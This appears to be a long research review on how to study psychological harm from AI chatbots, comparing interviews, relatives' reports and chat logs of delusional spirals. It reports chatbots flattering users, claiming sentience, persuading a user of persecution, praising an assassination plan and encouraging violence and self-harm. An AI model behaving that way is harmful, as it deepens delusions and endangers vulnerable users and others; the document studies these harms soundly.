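Nielsen and Osler's argument relies on Husserl's idea of the lifeworld, the familiar world that people take for granted before they form any opinions about it. Other people help sustain that world. When a woman sees a chair, she takes it to be there for everyone, and if she is wrong about something, another person can correct her from their own point of view. Nielsen and Osler argue that a chatbot has no point of view of its own and tends to align its replies with what the user says. Yet it can feel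 like another person, so the user gets the experience of sharing a world with someone without the resistance a real person would provide.

Other researchers had already used "epistemic drift" for a gradual loss of confidence in shared knowledge. Nielsen and Osler add "existential drift", a gradual change in what seems real and ordinary. They think it could take two forms. Some users would feel a growing tension between the world they inhabit with the chatbot and the one around them, while others would feel none because the chatbot's company hides their isolation. A loneliness questionnaire or a classifier that tracks the user's mood could miss the second form, if it exists.

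Nielsen and Osler don't expect this to happen to most users, for whom a chatbot is one voice among many. They worry more about people who are already isolated or unwell. They also distinguish existential drift from psychosis, in which people can no longer step outside their own perspective and see how it looks to others. An interviewer could explore the difference by asking a man how his theory would sound to his brother. The man might still believe the theory but be able to explain why his brother would worry.

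*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against its sentience. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress. A phenomenologist would ask how the accounts then seemed to the user, who might have thought them mistaken, part of a cover-up, or irrelevant. More evidence might help someone who thinks the accounts are mistaken, but someone who suspects a cover-up could take it as confirmation.

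Being addressed by someone also matters. Nielsen and Osler argue that feeling seen and recognised can strengthen a person's whole way of experiencing the world, as well as particular beliefs. They also mention Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021. His Replika companion had called his plan "very wise" and said that it was "impressed" that he was an assassin. A classifier could label both remarks as validation, though only the second expresses admiration for Chail himself. Both remarks fit the argument, but we can't tell from them what Chail felt when he read them.

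Nielsen and Osler say less about agency, although it is just as important in some chats. Another user in the chat-log study asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another and kept revising it. The chatbot credited the user with having built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The log records who typed what, but not whether the user felt like an inventor, a rescuer or someone following instructions. A user who feels they are rescuing the chatbot may find it much harder to stop than one who feels they are inventing something.

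### An old illness or a new one?

Nielsen and Osler doubt that "AI psychosis" is a new illness. They use the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the content of an experience and its form. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in several disorders, and the same may be true of beliefs about chatbots. Machines have also long appeared in delusions. An 1810 account describes a man who believed a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. A label based on the presence of AI could therefore group together people who need different treatments. It could also discourage people from talking about a harmless attachment to a chatbot, which would make interview studies harder.

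They also argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in people without other risk factors, there would probably be many more cases by now. This argument is weaker than their others because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and news reports could easily miss a modest rise in an illness that also occurs without chatbots.

Osler's earlier paper, *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), instead used the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they think with, such as a notebook. On this view, delusions, distorted memories and distorted stories about oneself can take shape across the user and the chatbot together. This is a claim about how the thinking happens, so it could be true whatever the experience is like for the user. It gives a company a reason to study whole exchanges instead of judging the user's messages and the chatbot's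 replies separately.

### How much research there is

There is very little phenomenological research on harm from AI. Nielsen and Osler call their account of how existential drift might occur speculative. They also wrote that there was no systematic empirical research on AI and psychosis, only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries. That was slightly overstated, because the chat-log study was already available, but that study did not interview people about the structure of their experience.

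Many studies use the language of phenomenology without its methods. Yang and colleagues describe "lived experiences" of delusional spirals using semi-structured interviews. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) also describes users' lived experiences, but uses thematic analysis to study privacy. This is not a fault, because both teams were trying to answer other questions.

Eom and Renner (2026) come closer in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, for which they interviewed 20 people who used companion apps or general chatbots for company. Users experienced technical features, such as the chatbot's memory and constant availability, as qualities of a relationship, and their needs and expectations changed as the relationship went on. A phenomenologist could go further and ask how a stored fact comes to feel like being remembered. Eom and Renner instead related their findings to categories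 from media research, such as emotional release and self-expression.

There seem to be few or no IPA studies of harm among users of AI companions. The study of neuro-inclusive AI used IPA, with several interviews and surveys per person, but it was not about companions.

Interviews and chat logs have established that some people come to experience a chatbot as conscious or sacred. Nobody has shown that existential drift occurs as Nielsen and Osler describe it, that it comes before delusions or that recognising it early would prevent harm. To test their idea, researchers would need to interview heavy users repeatedly and compare those who developed delusions with those who did not. They could model the interviews on a 57-item checklist, described by Zahavi, that psychiatric clinicians use to explore changes in how patients experience things such as their bodies, time and other people. With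 a similar checklist for chatbot users, two interviewers could rate the same person independently and measure how well they agreed.

### Is applied phenomenology really phenomenology?

The leading proponents of these methods disagree about which of them count as phenomenology. Van Manen accused Smith of hijacking the word for a kind of psychological analysis. In van Manen's view, phenomenology requires the epoché and aims at experience as people live it, before they reflect on it. Smith (2018), in *Yes It Is Phenomenological*, replied that van Manen had misrepresented IPA, which deals with experience both before and after reflection. Smith had previously defended his approach by saying that philosophy does not own phenomenology.

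Zahavi largely agrees with van Manen about IPA, which he thinks has very little connection to philosophical phenomenology. But he thinks van Manen is wrong about the epoché. Husserl did not use it in his first major phenomenological work, and many of his early followers saw no need for it. Zahavi also counts nine kinds of "reduction" in van Manen's own method, plus five other methods and seven "heuristic moves", and doubts that this will help a nurse who wants to understand patients. He recommends treating phenomenology as an open-minded attitude and a set of theoretical tools. Barber defends a role for the epoché in psychology. Drawing on the philosopher Alfred Schutz, he argues that it is a more general human capacity, not just part of Husserl's philosophical project.

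Zahavi also criticizes van Manen's focus on what an experience is like, arguing that phenomenologists must study how the world appears in it as well. For someone who starts to use a wheelchair, a basement storeroom may become an unusable part of the house. In an interview about AI, a man who was in a delusional spiral may say that he felt excited, but people feel excited about many hobbies too. The interviewer would learn more by asking how the news, his job or a message from a worried friend looked to him at the time.

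Zahavi supports his case with a study of women's mastectomy scars that does not mention the epoché. The study used phenomenological ideas about the body to suggest that nurses could help patients regain a sense of normality by touching and examining their scars with them. A safety team could likewise judge research on AI by whether it reveals something useful that other methods missed.

John Paley raised a more serious objection in a 2017 book, arguing that Giorgi, Smith and van Manen did not make clear how researchers get from a text to its meaning. Van Manen answered in *Phenomenology and Meaning Attribution* that Paley had misunderstood the task. He wrote that phenomenologists begin with the meaning of an experience and try to find words for it, and that Paley had judged van Manen's work by a single introductory book from 1990. Paley (2018) responded in *Meaning, lived experience, empathy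 and boredom* that van Manen had systematically misrepresented the 2017 book.

Van Manen's answer is unlikely to satisfy a safety team, which would need to know whether another researcher would draw the same meaning from the same interview. Giorgi's method allows a partial check because it puts the participant's words and the researcher's description in side-by-side columns. Englander and Morley compare this to showing one's work in mathematics. But they prefer to report the finished structure with few quotations, so readers can check the steps only if the researchers also publish the columns.

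In the invented example, a sceptic could object to the claim that the sister had "faded" from the woman's mind, since "I was just glad it was done" may mean only that the woman was tired. With both columns, the sceptic can at least identify the doubtful step, and the researcher can go back and ask the woman what she meant.

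## What do first-hand accounts get wrong or leave out?

A researcher who doubts an interpretation of a user's account can ask the user what they meant, but the user may have forgotten important details or never noticed them. People around the user sometimes saw what the user missed, so comparing users' accounts of harm with those of their relatives is a good way to look for gaps.

### What relatives report and users don't

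Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London made this comparison in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. They used web forms that the Human Line, the support group for users and their families, collected between August 2025 and February 2026. After discarding duplicates and forms with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Most of the second-hand accounts came from partners or close relatives.

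Raters with clinical experience worked in pairs. For each feature, such as loss of sleep, they decided whether the account clearly described it, possibly mentioned it, did not mention it or ruled it out. A third rater settled disagreements. The percentages below include only clear descriptions.

| Feature | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
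| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

The gap between first-hand and second-hand accounts was 53.9 percentage points for isolation, 37.9 for loss of insight and 28.9 for relationship breakdown. Loss of insight, which is common in acute delusions, means that someone can't recognise that their own beliefs or state are disordered. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why affected people report less. A man who still believes he is rescuing a sentient machine has no reason to report harm, so the users who wrote in had probably recovered at least some insight. Eight first-hand accounts described a recovery, but no second-hand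 accounts did. Ongoing symptoms appeared in 24 second-hand accounts and only 6 first-hand ones.

Relatives may also write about worse or more conspicuous cases. A wife might not look for a support group until her marriage is collapsing, and all 11 divorces were in second-hand accounts. The four deaths by suicide were too, but those people could not have written their own accounts. Hospital admissions, however, were not much more common in relatives' accounts, as they should have been if relatives were simply describing worse cases. This is not decisive, because more than half of the affected people reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, which may have made them more likely to be admitted anyway.

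The questions themselves may also have raised the isolation figure of 84.4 per cent. The relatives' form asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and it listed isolation again among the harms to tick. People are more likely to report something when asked about it than to bring it up themselves.

The two sets of accounts also describe rather different people. The median age was 30 in the first-hand accounts and 38 in the second-hand ones, and 12 of the 13 people under 18 wrote for themselves. The support group removed identifying details before passing the forms on, so the researchers could not match a user's account with a relative's to see how often the two disagreed about the same events.

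The last three rows of the table show the opposite pattern. Users know what the chatbot wrote and how hard it was to stop replying, while relatives see only a closed door or a person who no longer comes to dinner. A company that relied on relatives' accounts would learn a lot about isolation but almost nothing about chatbots that encourage harm.

### Why the accounts were hard to code

The first two raters often disagreed before the third became involved. The table shows their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

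| Feature | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 100% | 1.00 |
| Admission to hospital | 89.2% | 0.74 |
| Loss of insight | 76.8% | 0.58 |
| Relationship breakdown | 76.8% | 0.57 |
| Delusions | 70.8% | 0.52 |
| First presentation of a new mental illness | 74.1% | 0.35 |
| Harm to others | 93.5% | 0.27 |

Raters agree about a death or a hospital stay because one plain sentence is enough to establish it, but delusions are harder to identify. If a sister writes, "He said it was alive and he stopped listening to us," one rater may see a delusion and another a family argument about an odd opinion. To decide, they would need to know how firmly he held the belief and whether he ever considered that he might be wrong. Morrin and colleagues say that the brief accounts did not always describe either, and raters can't ask follow-up questions when they have only a written form.

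A first presentation of a new illness is even harder to identify, because the rater has to know that the person was well before. The relatives' form did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so the raters had to rely on whatever relatives happened to mention. This makes the 27-point gap on this feature much less trustworthy than the others.

Harm to others has a low kappa partly because it is rare. The raters disagreed about roughly 12 of the 185 accounts, and the final count included only 5. Different raters might easily have produced a figure half or twice as large.

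A harm or other event that an account doesn't mention may still have happened. For example, only three accounts clearly described a chatbot that challenged the person's beliefs, but few people who write to a support group about a chatbot would think to list the times it disagreed with them.

### What memory does to an account

First-hand accounts often leave out when the harm began. Only 33 of the 95 affected people gave a date, compared with 53 of the 90 relatives and friends. Some may have forgotten the date or not wanted to give it, and a harm that builds up over months has no obvious first day.

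People can also misremember what they used to think. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people can explain their own behaviour, describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell. In experiments of this kind, people write an essay against their own opinion, and those who feel they chose to write it tend to shift towards the view they defended. Bem and McConnell asked people afterwards what their opinion had been a week earlier. Those whose opinions had shifted said they had thought the same all along, while a comparison group remembered their earlier views accurately.

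Interviews may also miss the distorted value judgments that Sharma and colleagues could not find in their main sample of chats. A woman whose sense of right and wrong has shifted after a year of asking a chatbot for verdicts may sincerely tell an interviewer that she always felt this way. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting the change if they had asked about her values before the year began.

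### Who comes forward

Most researchers find affected people through support groups, forums and news stories, and each route favours certain kinds of experience. According to NPR, Etienne Brisson helped found the Human Line after a relative spent three weeks in hospital. He searched Reddit for similar stories and wrote to about 25 people in the first week. Ten replied, and six described a death or a hospital stay. That proportion reflects whom he contacted, since he was looking for people in trouble.

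News stories attract people with similar experiences. The man who recognised himself in an article about Allan Brooks found the group through that article. A woman who has gradually stopped making decisions without a chatbot would probably not recognise herself in a story about secret mathematics, and might never think of her experience as a harm.

Groups can also affect how people explain what happened to them. In the Human Line's early days, members spent much of their time reading chat transcripts and learning how language models work. This probably helped many of them understand what had happened, but it also means that ten members' matching explanations can't be counted as ten independent accounts.

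Academic projects recruit in a similar way. SPIRALS, a Stanford research project, asks visitors to its website whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. This is a sensible way to find cases, but it leaves out people who had similar conversations without being harmed. Researchers would need to include those people to work out what made the difference.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums for *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* and used language models to identify themes. Difficulty with self-regulation, which included addiction and relapse, was the most common concern, accounting for about 39 per cent of posts in their breakdown. One of the forums is called ChatbotAddiction, so that percentage mostly reflects the choice of forums, though the posts are useful for learning how people describe trying to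 stop.

### Why such accounts give neither a rate nor a cause

The Human Line's forms yielded 185 usable accounts in six months. Nobody knows what share of the people harmed had heard of the forms, so the total number affected could be a few hundred or hundreds of thousands. Morrin and colleagues say they were looking for early warning signs and did not set out to estimate prevalence.

They are equally cautious about cause. In most of the accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. It also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats that month. Either change could have contributed, but chatbot use was also growing. The form opened in August 2025 and collection ended in February, so people whose troubles began that winter may not have recognised them in time to report them.

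Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had played a part in the delusions. They had to believe this to take part, so their accounts can't confirm it. The accounts can supply details that bear on cause, such as a change of medication just before the delusions began, or a delusional idea that first appeared in one of the chatbot's replies.

### Do people know why they did something?

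Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested that position had influenced their choice.

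Another study showed that people can mistake an effect for a cause. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. Disliking him had made these traits seem worse, but the students said the traits had made them dislike him. Similarly, someone who rereads a chatbot's advice after a divorce may find it cold without realising that the divorce has changed how they read it.

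Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour by picking a cause that seems plausible, as an onlooker would, rather than by recalling what went on in their minds. Their explanations are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. By this reasoning, a chatbot is now an easy cause for users to name, whether or not it was responsible, because the long log makes it noticeable and the many newspaper reports of similar cases make it plausible. If the chatbot was the cause, the same habit would lead them to the right answer.

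*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they thought people would be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Because they chose the situations this way, their studies show that people can be badly mistaken about causes, but not how often they are in ordinary life.

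More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which people made choices and then described how they had made them. The researchers compared these descriptions with computer models that inferred the process from the choices. Accuracy varied but was often high, and people did better than informed observers, which suggests that they have some insight into their own choices that onlookers lack. Still, choosing between options on a researcher's list is much simpler than deciding to leave a husband after months of conversations with a chatbot.

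### Whether a better interview helps

Swedish researchers led by Petter Johansson tested what people know about their own choices. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give back the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice. Most people did not point out the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

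In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 students and added a guided interview of the kind that became micro-phenomenology. Each student made 15 choices, and the experimenter switched the photograph in three of them. After two of these switches, the experimenter only asked for reasons. After the other, the photograph stayed face down for 17 to 45 minutes while the interviewer took the student back through the moment of choice.

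| When the student noticed the switch | After an ordinary question | After a guided interview |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph again | 5 of 48 (10%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| At any stage, including after the researchers explained the trick | 16 of 48 (33%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |

The paper usually cites figures of 80 and 33 per cent. These are impressive, especially as the interview gave students more time to forget, but they include students who spoke up only when the researchers questioned them at the end. Even after a guided interview, only about a third noticed at once. The paper also gives the number of guided trials as 24 in one place and 25 in another, though this makes little difference to the result.

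The same person switched the photographs and conducted the interviews, so the interviewer knew which face each student had chosen. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that using two people would have changed the trick, and that the recordings show the interviewer suggested nothing about the faces. A more basic problem is that a student can remember which face she picked and still be wrong about what drew her to it. The interviewer repeatedly asked students to picture the faces again, and Petitmengin and colleagues themselves say this is why students noticed the switch more often. Yet they conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose must also have been reliable.

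Some of the students who said nothing may have noticed anyway. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments with 64 people, whose pupils widened when they saw a picture they had not chosen, whether or not they mentioned it. Many later identified switches they had not mentioned at the time. If people often notice and keep quiet, a long and attentive interview might make them more willing to speak without improving their memory.

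Whether people speak up also depends on who is asking. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people were more likely to report that their choice had been switched when the experimenter seemed less competent. In an interview about harm, an expert on delusional spirals might tell a man that his chatbot must have flattered him. He may remember that it mostly argued with him, but assume that the expert knows better. An interviewer can reduce this risk by waiting to offer any interpretation until he has described what the chatbot said, and by making it easy for him to disagree.

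It is also unclear whether the method works without a skilled interviewer. In *First-person access to decision-making using micro-phenomenological self-inquiry* (2021), untrained people guided themselves with a written document and did not show the improvement found in the original experiment. The researchers could not tell whether the written format had failed, the participants needed training or the original experiment was weak. A company that emailed users a list of probing questions therefore could not assume it would get the same results as an interviewer.

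Supporters of these methods acknowledge that reports can be inaccurate. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, accept that one person's report may be flawed if researchers treat it as a complete and objective description of how that person's mind works.

In *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel used one woman's reports to debate how accurately people can describe their own experience. She carried a beeper that went off at random and noted what was in her mind just before each beep. Both men then questioned her about those moments. Hurlburt, who had developed the method, thought that people could describe a single recent moment fairly accurately if questioned carefully. Schwitzgebel thought they could be wrong even about that, and he remained doubtful about many of the details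 she gave.

They did not settle the argument, but both were wary of people's general statements about their own experience. Researchers who study AI harm can apply the same caution. A general claim such as "Talking to it always calmed me down" deserves less trust than an account of one evening, which the researcher can also compare with that evening's chat.

### Should two coders have to agree?

A low kappa is a serious problem for Morrin and colleagues' percentages, because different raters would have produced different ones. But many qualitative researchers reject kappa as a test of their own work. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed one of the most widely used forms of thematic analysis, argue that coding is interpretation. In their reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher's knowledge and perspective help produce the themes, and there is no single correct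 code for a second person to find. Two coders may agree closely only because they trained together or because their codes are too superficial to cause disagreement.

Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed other standards in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). They wanted findings to be credible, and said researchers can help by spending a long time with participants and asking them to comment on the interpretation. Researchers should also describe the setting in enough detail for readers to judge whether the findings apply elsewhere, and keep records that let an outsider check how they reached their conclusions and whether the data support them.

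These standards suit a study of what a harm consists of, but some are hard to apply to delusions. A man in a delusional spiral may reject the researcher's interpretation because he has lost insight. His rejection is still worth recording, but it can't count against the interpretation the way it would if he were well. An outside check of the records avoids this problem, but it shows only that the interpretation is reasonable. Another researcher might have reached a different, equally reasonable one.

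Whether researchers need to measure agreement between coders should depend on how they use the codes. If they use them to describe how dependence feels, a disagreement between two coders may be the most interesting part of the analysis, since it can reveal two kinds of dependence. If they count the codes, they are using them as measurements and need to report how well coders agree. Zhu and colleagues follow Braun and Clarke's framework, but they also use language models to assign one main theme to each post, and they report the results as percentages. Readers need to know how often a second coder would choose the same theme, regardless of the framework's position on interpretation.

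### What a larger sample can settle

A small interview sample can easily miss uncommon features of delusional spirals. If a feature occurs in one spiral in ten, nine interviews have about a 39 per cent chance of missing it, even if participants are chosen at random. With 30 interviews, the risk falls to about 4 per cent. If the feature occurs in only one spiral in a hundred, 30 interviews would still miss it about three times in four.

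Small samples also give very rough percentages. If 8 of 20 randomly chosen users say that a chatbot's message didn't sound like them, the true share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 61 per cent. Few interview studies choose people at random, so the uncertainty is usually even greater.

A larger sample reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct for how people came to take part. The difference in reported isolation between 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts is far too large to be chance, but collecting ten times as many accounts would not establish how much of it comes from users' loss of insight and how much from relatives reporting worse cases. Asking both partners in each couple the same questions could separate the two, and a few dozen couples might be enough.

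### What Sophie Rottenberg told only a chatbot

Sometimes the transcript contains what everyone around the person missed. Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents knew she was anxious, sleeping badly and, by Thanksgiving, depressed. She was living with them, and they had helped her find doctors and a therapist. But her mother, Laura Reiley, says that Sophie's parents, therapist and best friend did not know how serious her condition was.

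Months later, the friend asked to look at Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Much of it was about recipes, job applications and names for a puppy. Rottenberg had also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and told it that she was having suicidal thoughts.

A researcher who interviewed Rottenberg's family that winter would have heard about a difficult job search. Rottenberg herself might have told an interviewer no more than she told her therapist. The log was also a first-hand account, written at the time and for a listener whose judgement she may not have feared. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for the story, saw the same shame about being unwell in it that Reiley now recognises in her daughter.

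Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships with real people, and her daughter might still be alive. She may be right, but the log can't show what her daughter would have done without it. Someone that ashamed might have told nobody. It's also unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted the crisis line that ChatGPT recommended. Whiteside thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to talk to her therapist about her distress, and an interviewer would have needed to ask the same thing.

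## Do transcripts and people's own accounts agree?

Sophie Rottenberg's parents knew she was depressed, but they learned how serious it was only from her chat log. She had told different things to different listeners, so neither source was wrong. Other disagreements involve a mistake, such as misremembering who suggested what. Researchers can tell these cases apart most easily when they have transcripts and accounts from the same people, but few studies of AI harm have both.

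### Chat logs from 19 people

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a team led by Jared Moore at Stanford University collected logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose relatives had. Many came from the Human Line. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Two people account for nearly half of the messages, so the researchers calculated most rates for each person and then averaged them.

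The researchers developed 28 codes, or labels for single messages, in five groups: sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Some codes apply to the user's messages and others to the chatbot's. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. Most codes counted if they scored at least seven, but codes about harm and a few others needed at least nine.

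Seven of the researchers then checked 560 messages, with three judging each one. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the model and the human majority, so the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. But the researchers had picked half of these messages because the model had flagged them. In the half they picked at random, kappa fell to 0.448. The model flagged 49 of those 280 messages, while a majority of the human raters flagged 25.

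Accuracy also varied a great deal from code to code.

| Code | Average share of messages | Flags that people confirmed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% of the chatbot's | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% of the chatbot's | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of the chatbot's | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's | 13 of 14 |
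| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% of the user's | 8 of 12 |

These test samples are very small, but the figure for sentience is more trustworthy than the one for grand significance. The human raters hardly agreed with one another about grand significance either (kappa 0.167).

All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The logs can't show whether romance kept people talking or whether people already inclined to talk for a long time were more likely to express romantic interest,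 but an interviewer could at least ask them why they stayed.

Two researchers read every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressing thoughts of hurting others. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9 per cent. It discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of the violent cases and encouraged it in 33.3 per cent, although another passage in the paper gives the latter figure as 17 per cent.

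The rates of encouragement are unreliable because they depend on the model's labels for the chatbot's replies, and people confirmed only three of the ten flags for encouraging violence that they checked. Only two of the 19 users wrote five or more violent messages. The logs do contain such replies, though. One user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and seek retribution afterwards.

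### What the interviews corroborate

The Stanford team also interviewed many of these people for Yang and colleagues' study of delusional spirals. The team writes that "their accounts corroborate their chat logs". Journalists had investigated some of the cases, and their reporting confirmed real-life events described in the logs. This makes it unlikely that the users invented their stories or were only playing a role.

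It is harder to know what else the interviews confirm, because the paper does not say how many of the 19 people gave interviews, which statements the researchers compared or whether any account conflicted with a log. Users can confirm that they came to believe their chatbot was conscious, but not that it implied this in a fifth of its messages. They also can't know whether they would have become deluded without it. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so only other people can describe that user's life outside the chat.

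People's accounts may not be independent of their chat logs. People who find, export and submit their chats have a good reason to reread them, and members of the Human Line used to go through transcripts together. An interviewee who correctly recalls what the chatbot wrote may be remembering a later rereading rather than the original conversation.

The way the researchers chose logs also ruled out some kinds of disagreement between transcripts and people's accounts. They recruited people through reports of harm and then left out logs that did not appear to show delusions.

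| | Log shows delusions | Log shows no delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports harm | In the study | Left out |
| Nobody reports harm | Not recruited | Not recruited |

Each of the three missing groups could have taught the researchers something. Someone who reports harm but has an ordinary-looking log may have suffered in a way the text doesn't show, or may be blaming the chatbot for something it didn't do. If someone were doing well despite a log full of cosmic theories, that would suggest the codes also pick up harmless enthusiasm. The researchers say their codes describe these 19 people and can't separate delusional chats from others, so they didn't need the missing groups for their purpose. But the way they selected the logs guaranteed some agreement between the logs and the accounts.

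A stricter test would be fairly easy to run. Before people reread their chats, an interviewer could ask who first suggested that the chatbot was conscious, roughly when, and whether it ever disagreed with them. Another researcher, who had not heard the interview, could answer the same questions from the log. How often the answers matched on each question would show which parts of such accounts researchers can trust when they have no log.

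### Emotional signals on ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, made two comparisons between transcripts and the same people's own accounts. It used 25 classifiers for emotional signals, such as a user seeking comfort or a chatbot using a pet name. OpenAI has published the instructions for these classifiers.

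In the first comparison, the researchers linked ChatGPT users' survey responses to their chats. The survey received 4,076 responses, but the linked analysis covers only about 400 people, all heavy users of voice mode who chatted mostly in English. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the classifiers in a larger share of their chats. They more often wrote affectionately, attributed human qualities to ChatGPT and sought support from it.

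This match is reassuring, but the design of the classifiers made it likely. One of them detects users who turn to the chatbot for company, and its instructions list "referring to the chatbot as a friend" as a sign. Someone who calls ChatGPT a friend in a survey probably also does so in a chat. The result suggests that the classifiers can recognise how people talk about the relationship, but it doesn't show whether the relationship is good or bad for them.

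The second comparison was part of a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the 28 days. Participants were supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Participants filled in questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use of it. The researchers also ran the classifiers on the 31,857 conversations.

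Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional signals in their chats, and those with more social contact showed fewer. They found no similar pattern for people's early answers about dependence and problematic use. This is a serious gap, because two of the main classifiers are meant to pick out chats that suggest either one.

The questionnaires and the classifiers may measure different things. The questionnaire on problematic use covers preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control, and a person can be preoccupied with ChatGPT without typing anything. One classifier looks for distress when the chatbot is unavailable, but users can't write to it then, so the classifier can detect only what they mention afterwards. Few participants may have been dependent enough for a pattern to appear, or the dependence questionnaire may have been a poor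 measure of dependence on a chatbot, since it came from research on affective dependence in relationships.

Transcripts and people's own accounts disagreed even more clearly when compared by assigned topic. People assigned personal topics triggered more emotional signals than people with no set topic. Yet after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting, the personal-topic group reported less dependence and less problematic use, though more loneliness. These differences faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer. A company that used emotional signals to measure dependence would have worried about the wrong group. The classifiers probably labeled the chats correctly as emotional, but the researchers had made the chats emotional by assigning prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory."

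The two sources agreed better about heavy use. The people who spent the most time with ChatGPT showed more emotional signals in their chats, reported more dependence and had less contact with others by the end of the study. Chat length may explain part of this, because heavy users had longer chats and one flagged message was enough to flag a whole chat. Correcting for length lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat, but the pattern remained. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, because the researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use.

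In ordinary ChatGPT use, most of the classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. But when the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, there was no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Even if the classifiers labelled the ordinary chats correctly, an analyst who concluded from the labels that voice was the cause would have been wrong.

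### Do professionals collaborate with AI or delegate to it?

In December 2025, Anthropic compared interviews with transcripts to see how people use AI at work. A version of Claude prompted to conduct research interviews spoke to 1,000 people from a range of occupations. Of these, 65 per cent described AI's main role in their work as augmentation (working on tasks with them) and 35 per cent as automation (doing tasks for them). An earlier analysis of Claude chats had classified 47 per cent of tasks as augmentation and 49 per cent as automation.

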